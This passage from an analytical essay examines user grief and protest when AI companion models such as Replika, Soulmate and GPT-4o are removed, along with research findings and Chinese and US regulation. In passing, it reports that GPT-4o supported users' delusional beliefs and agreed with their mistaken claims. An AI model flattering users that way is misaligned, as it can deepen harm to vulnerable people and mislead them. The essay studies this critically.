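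De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts made in Replika's Reddit communities before and after the removal. Posts per day rose from about 93 to 374, and negative posts per day from 23 to 141. Negativity had not risen at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Serious distress was therefore rare among the posts, but bad enough that moderators shared links to suicide prevention hotlines.

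De Freitas has since published a wider study that also covers the launch of GPT-5. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that his team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

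The size of the increase depends on the method, since the daily counts in the earlier study imply a rise for Replika from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas acknowledges that words in a post are not a clinical assessment and that Reddit users are not typical. The two updates are good evidence that a sudden change distresses some users, but they can't show how many. Nor can they show whether those users were dependent, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

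The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's notice. According to Scientific American, Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

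Syracuse iSchool notes that a few people were merely disappointed to lose their companions, while others were deeply distraught. The week's notice gave them time to say goodbye and save what they could. It may have softened the loss, but the study had no comparison group of people who lost a companion without warning.

It is less clear whether a company should let users restore the original companion. In another imagined update, De Freitas and colleagues told some of 320 companion users that their companion had turned cold. Among these users, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if they couldn't restore the original and 39 if they could. That was still well above the average of 16 among people who had the same option but whose companion hadn't changed. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, those who heard about the option mourned more than those who didn't, perhaps because it made them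 suspect a hidden change.

For *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn read about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. They found that users who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to repair it. One described being addicted to a cycle of restoring his companion and losing her again. Those who saw the loss as final were more likely to move on. People who had chosen to leave seemed to find more closure, though they may already have been more ready to leave.

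These findings are compatible if it helps people to know they can return to an old model, but keeps them waiting when they are unsure whether they can. OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o, so campaigners have some reason to think protest could work again. A developer should either promise access until a stated date or say plainly that the change is final.

### Lost choice and the language of rights

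Some of the anger may come from how a company removes a model. Lai tested this by searching the 1,482 #keep4o posts for phrases about losing a choice and for phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Of the posts that mentioned a lost choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For explicit complaints of lost choice, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Grief and betrayal were not significantly more common in either case.

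If the association is real, a company could prevent some of the protest by leaving people a choice, without having to decide whether their attachment is healthy. It shouldn't expect this to prevent the grief.

However, the result depends on very few posts. Only 72 made an explicit complaint. Of these, 31 used coercive words such as "forced", and about half of those 31 also mentioned rights. Of the other 41, 15% mentioned rights, the same share as in posts with no explicit complaint. The association between explicit complaints and mentions of rights therefore comes entirely from 31 posts, and these may come from fewer than 31 people, since some accounts posted dozens of times.

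The two lists of phrases also overlap. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercion and "consent" is an example of the language of rights, so one complaint could count as both. The search found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice. Those readers labelled every post for the language of rights too, so repeating the comparison with their labels would be a better test. Even that test couldn't show that losing the choice caused the protest, because someone who already thinks in terms of rights may be quicker to call a change "forced".

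### Weighing rare severe harm against common benefit

Suppose a developer is thinking of replacing a model with a million users. To compare very different effects, it expresses them all in years of healthy life. These figures are invented:

- The replacement would avoid 50 severe cases a year, such as psychotic episodes and suicides. Each costs five years on average, so the change saves 250 years.
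- The old model gives 200,000 people a benefit worth 0.01 years each (nearly four days), or 2,000 years in total. The replacement provides 90% of that benefit, so the change costs 200 years.
- Grief over the old model costs 10,000 attached users the equivalent of three days each, or about 82 years.

In the first year, the change would cost 32 years more than it saved. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

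| Changed assumption | Net effect of replacing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 32 years lost |
| Grief costs one day each | 23 years gained |
| Grief costs ten days each | 224 years lost |
| The replacement provides all of the benefit | 168 years gained |
| The replacement provides 80% of the benefit | 232 years lost |
| The replacement avoids 5 severe cases | 257 years lost |
| The replacement avoids 500 severe cases | 2,218 years gained |

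Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the answer, but the number of severe cases matters most because it is the most uncertain. Replacing the model does more good than harm if it avoids at least 57 cases per million users a year, and nobody knows the real number to within a factor of ten. Only cases that the old model causes and the new one wouldn't should count, so a tally of everyone who became ill while using GPT-4o would be far too high.

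The result also depends on the period, because grief comes once while the other effects recur every year. Over two years, the same assumptions give a gain of 18 years.

A developer could also keep the old model but train it to stop supporting delusional beliefs. If that avoided only 20 severe cases and reduced the benefit by 1%, it would gain 80 years in the first year, provided that users hardly noticed the difference. On these figures, retraining the model is better than either withdrawing it or leaving it alone.

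In this calculation, enough small benefits can outweigh a death, which many people reject. Those people could instead set a limit on severe harm and compare only the options within it, but they would still need to know how many severe cases each option causes.

### When dependence becomes a legal category

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. As 姜 quotes them, providers must not pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence or addiction, harming users' real relationships. The rule covers something close to sycophancy as well as dependence. The Chinese wording is unclear about whether inducing dependence is forbidden in itself or only when it damages relationships. A contented user who has lost nothing might fall under only the first reading.

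Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists other duties, including safety assessments, measures against addiction and stronger protection for minors and elderly people. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Workplace assistants and customer service tools are exempt, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

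China's rules regulate AI companions for adults but don't ban them. Even so, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed the companions that users had created (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Users had ten days' notice (Just Security, *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*). The law may not be the only reason. Doubao cited "product adjustment", and an industry observer thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects (quoted in Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

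Replika had done much the same in 2023, when an Italian order prompted by concern for minors led it to change the product for adults worldwide. Removing a whole feature is often cheaper for a company than working out which users a rule protects. Regulators should expect this, and could reduce the damage by requiring companies to give users notice and a way to export their conversations.

The removal affected people in very different situations. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a postgraduate, Li, who talked to her companion for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another woman, Tang, used the feature to develop characters for her stories. A third, Chen, modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and became addicted to the chats, which made her cling to the past. She is the kind of user the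 rules are meant to protect. But after the shutdown she paid to create a similar companion on another platform, so the removal did not end her attachment.

The timing made the harm worse for some users. A woman whom 姜 calls Zhan Wei had just finished making arrangements after a relative's death and wanted to talk to her companion about it, but the companion had been gone for three days.

姜 explains that many protesters denied being emotionally dependent and spoke of digital property instead, to argue more rationally and win support from outsiders. The law gives them another reason to deny dependence, because a user who says she depends on her companion is describing what the company is forbidden to cause. If people hide dependence to keep a product, a regulator will find it harder to learn whether its rules reduced it.

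The property claim also has merit of its own, though. One student had talked to an AI companion for 673 days but couldn't transfer the conversations, because another user had created the character. A right to export a complete chat history would help people like her, whether or not they are dependent.

New York and California passed laws on AI companions in 2025. Neither makes it an offence to cause emotional dependence.

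| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Operators need a procedure for detecting it and referring users to crisis services | Operators need a similar procedure and must publish it |
| Reminders that the companion is not human | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For anyone who might reasonably be misled, and every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break |
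| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026) compares the American laws with the draft of China's rules. It describes the American approach as a procedural defence that leaves users to decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product.

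The American laws depend less on disputed science, since people can agree more easily on what counts as a suicidal message than on what counts as dependence. But they give adults little protection against gradual losses. A woman who stops seeing her friends and never mentions self-harm would get only a reminder in New York, and perhaps nothing in California. China's rules could cover her, but they might also take an AI companion away from a user who is content with it.

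Lawsuits put further pressure on American companies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that lawyers planned to file a number of new cases. A family can sue over a death, but someone who misses a model for a month has little to claim. A company therefore takes a bigger legal risk by keeping a model that might be dangerous than by removing one that helps people. It also has a reason not to publish estimates of harm, because opposing lawyers could quote them.

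That pressure may still do some good, since a company that faced no legal risk would have less reason to look for rare injuries. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. That is a fair request about what caused a particular death, but it isn't a reason to delay precautions that are easy to take.

### Stating a risk without diagnosing people

Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The company may not have known how many people would grieve for the model, but the joke became hard to defend once they did. The eulogy also presented the model as someone who could die, and critics soon called users unwell for feeling much the same way about it.

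OpenAI had less excuse by November, when its employee "roon" posted that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. He later deleted the post. Researchers could test his complaint that the model was badly aligned, but grieving users could learn nothing from his wish except that someone at the company despised what they loved. Staff who post under their own accounts don't speak for their employer, but users have few other signs of what a company thinks of them.

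The formal announcement of GPT-4o's final retirement had a different fault. It didn't mention safety, so readers had to guess whether OpenAI's earlier concern about unhealthy reliance had played a part, and campaigners assumed the worst. A company should say whether it has a safety reason and, if so, what it is.

De Freitas shows how to describe a risk without insulting anyone. "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," he told Boles, adding that it can bring real benefits. In his account, the risk is that attached users become vulnerable to what a company does. This account puts some of the responsibility on the company, and a devoted user can agree with it without accepting that she is ill.

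If its tests supported the claims, a developer retiring a model could write something like this: "This model agrees with users' mistaken claims more often than its replacement does. We think it has harmed a small number of users, but we don't know how many. Preferring it doesn't mean you are one of them. Here are our tests and the result that would change our minds." Outsiders could check the first sentence, and the developer would not be telling readers what is wrong with them.

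Diagnostic language can also stop people from talking. 姜 interviewed a woman whose mother decided she was delusional after hearing about her AI partner. Several others stopped mentioning their companions after meeting with incomprehension or contempt. A developer most needs to hear from these people if some of them are in trouble. A company can acknowledge that losing a model hurts without agreeing that the model was a person. Before an announcement, it could also show two versions of the wording to random groups of users, then ask how they feel about the change and whether they would tell a friend or a doctor if they were struggling.
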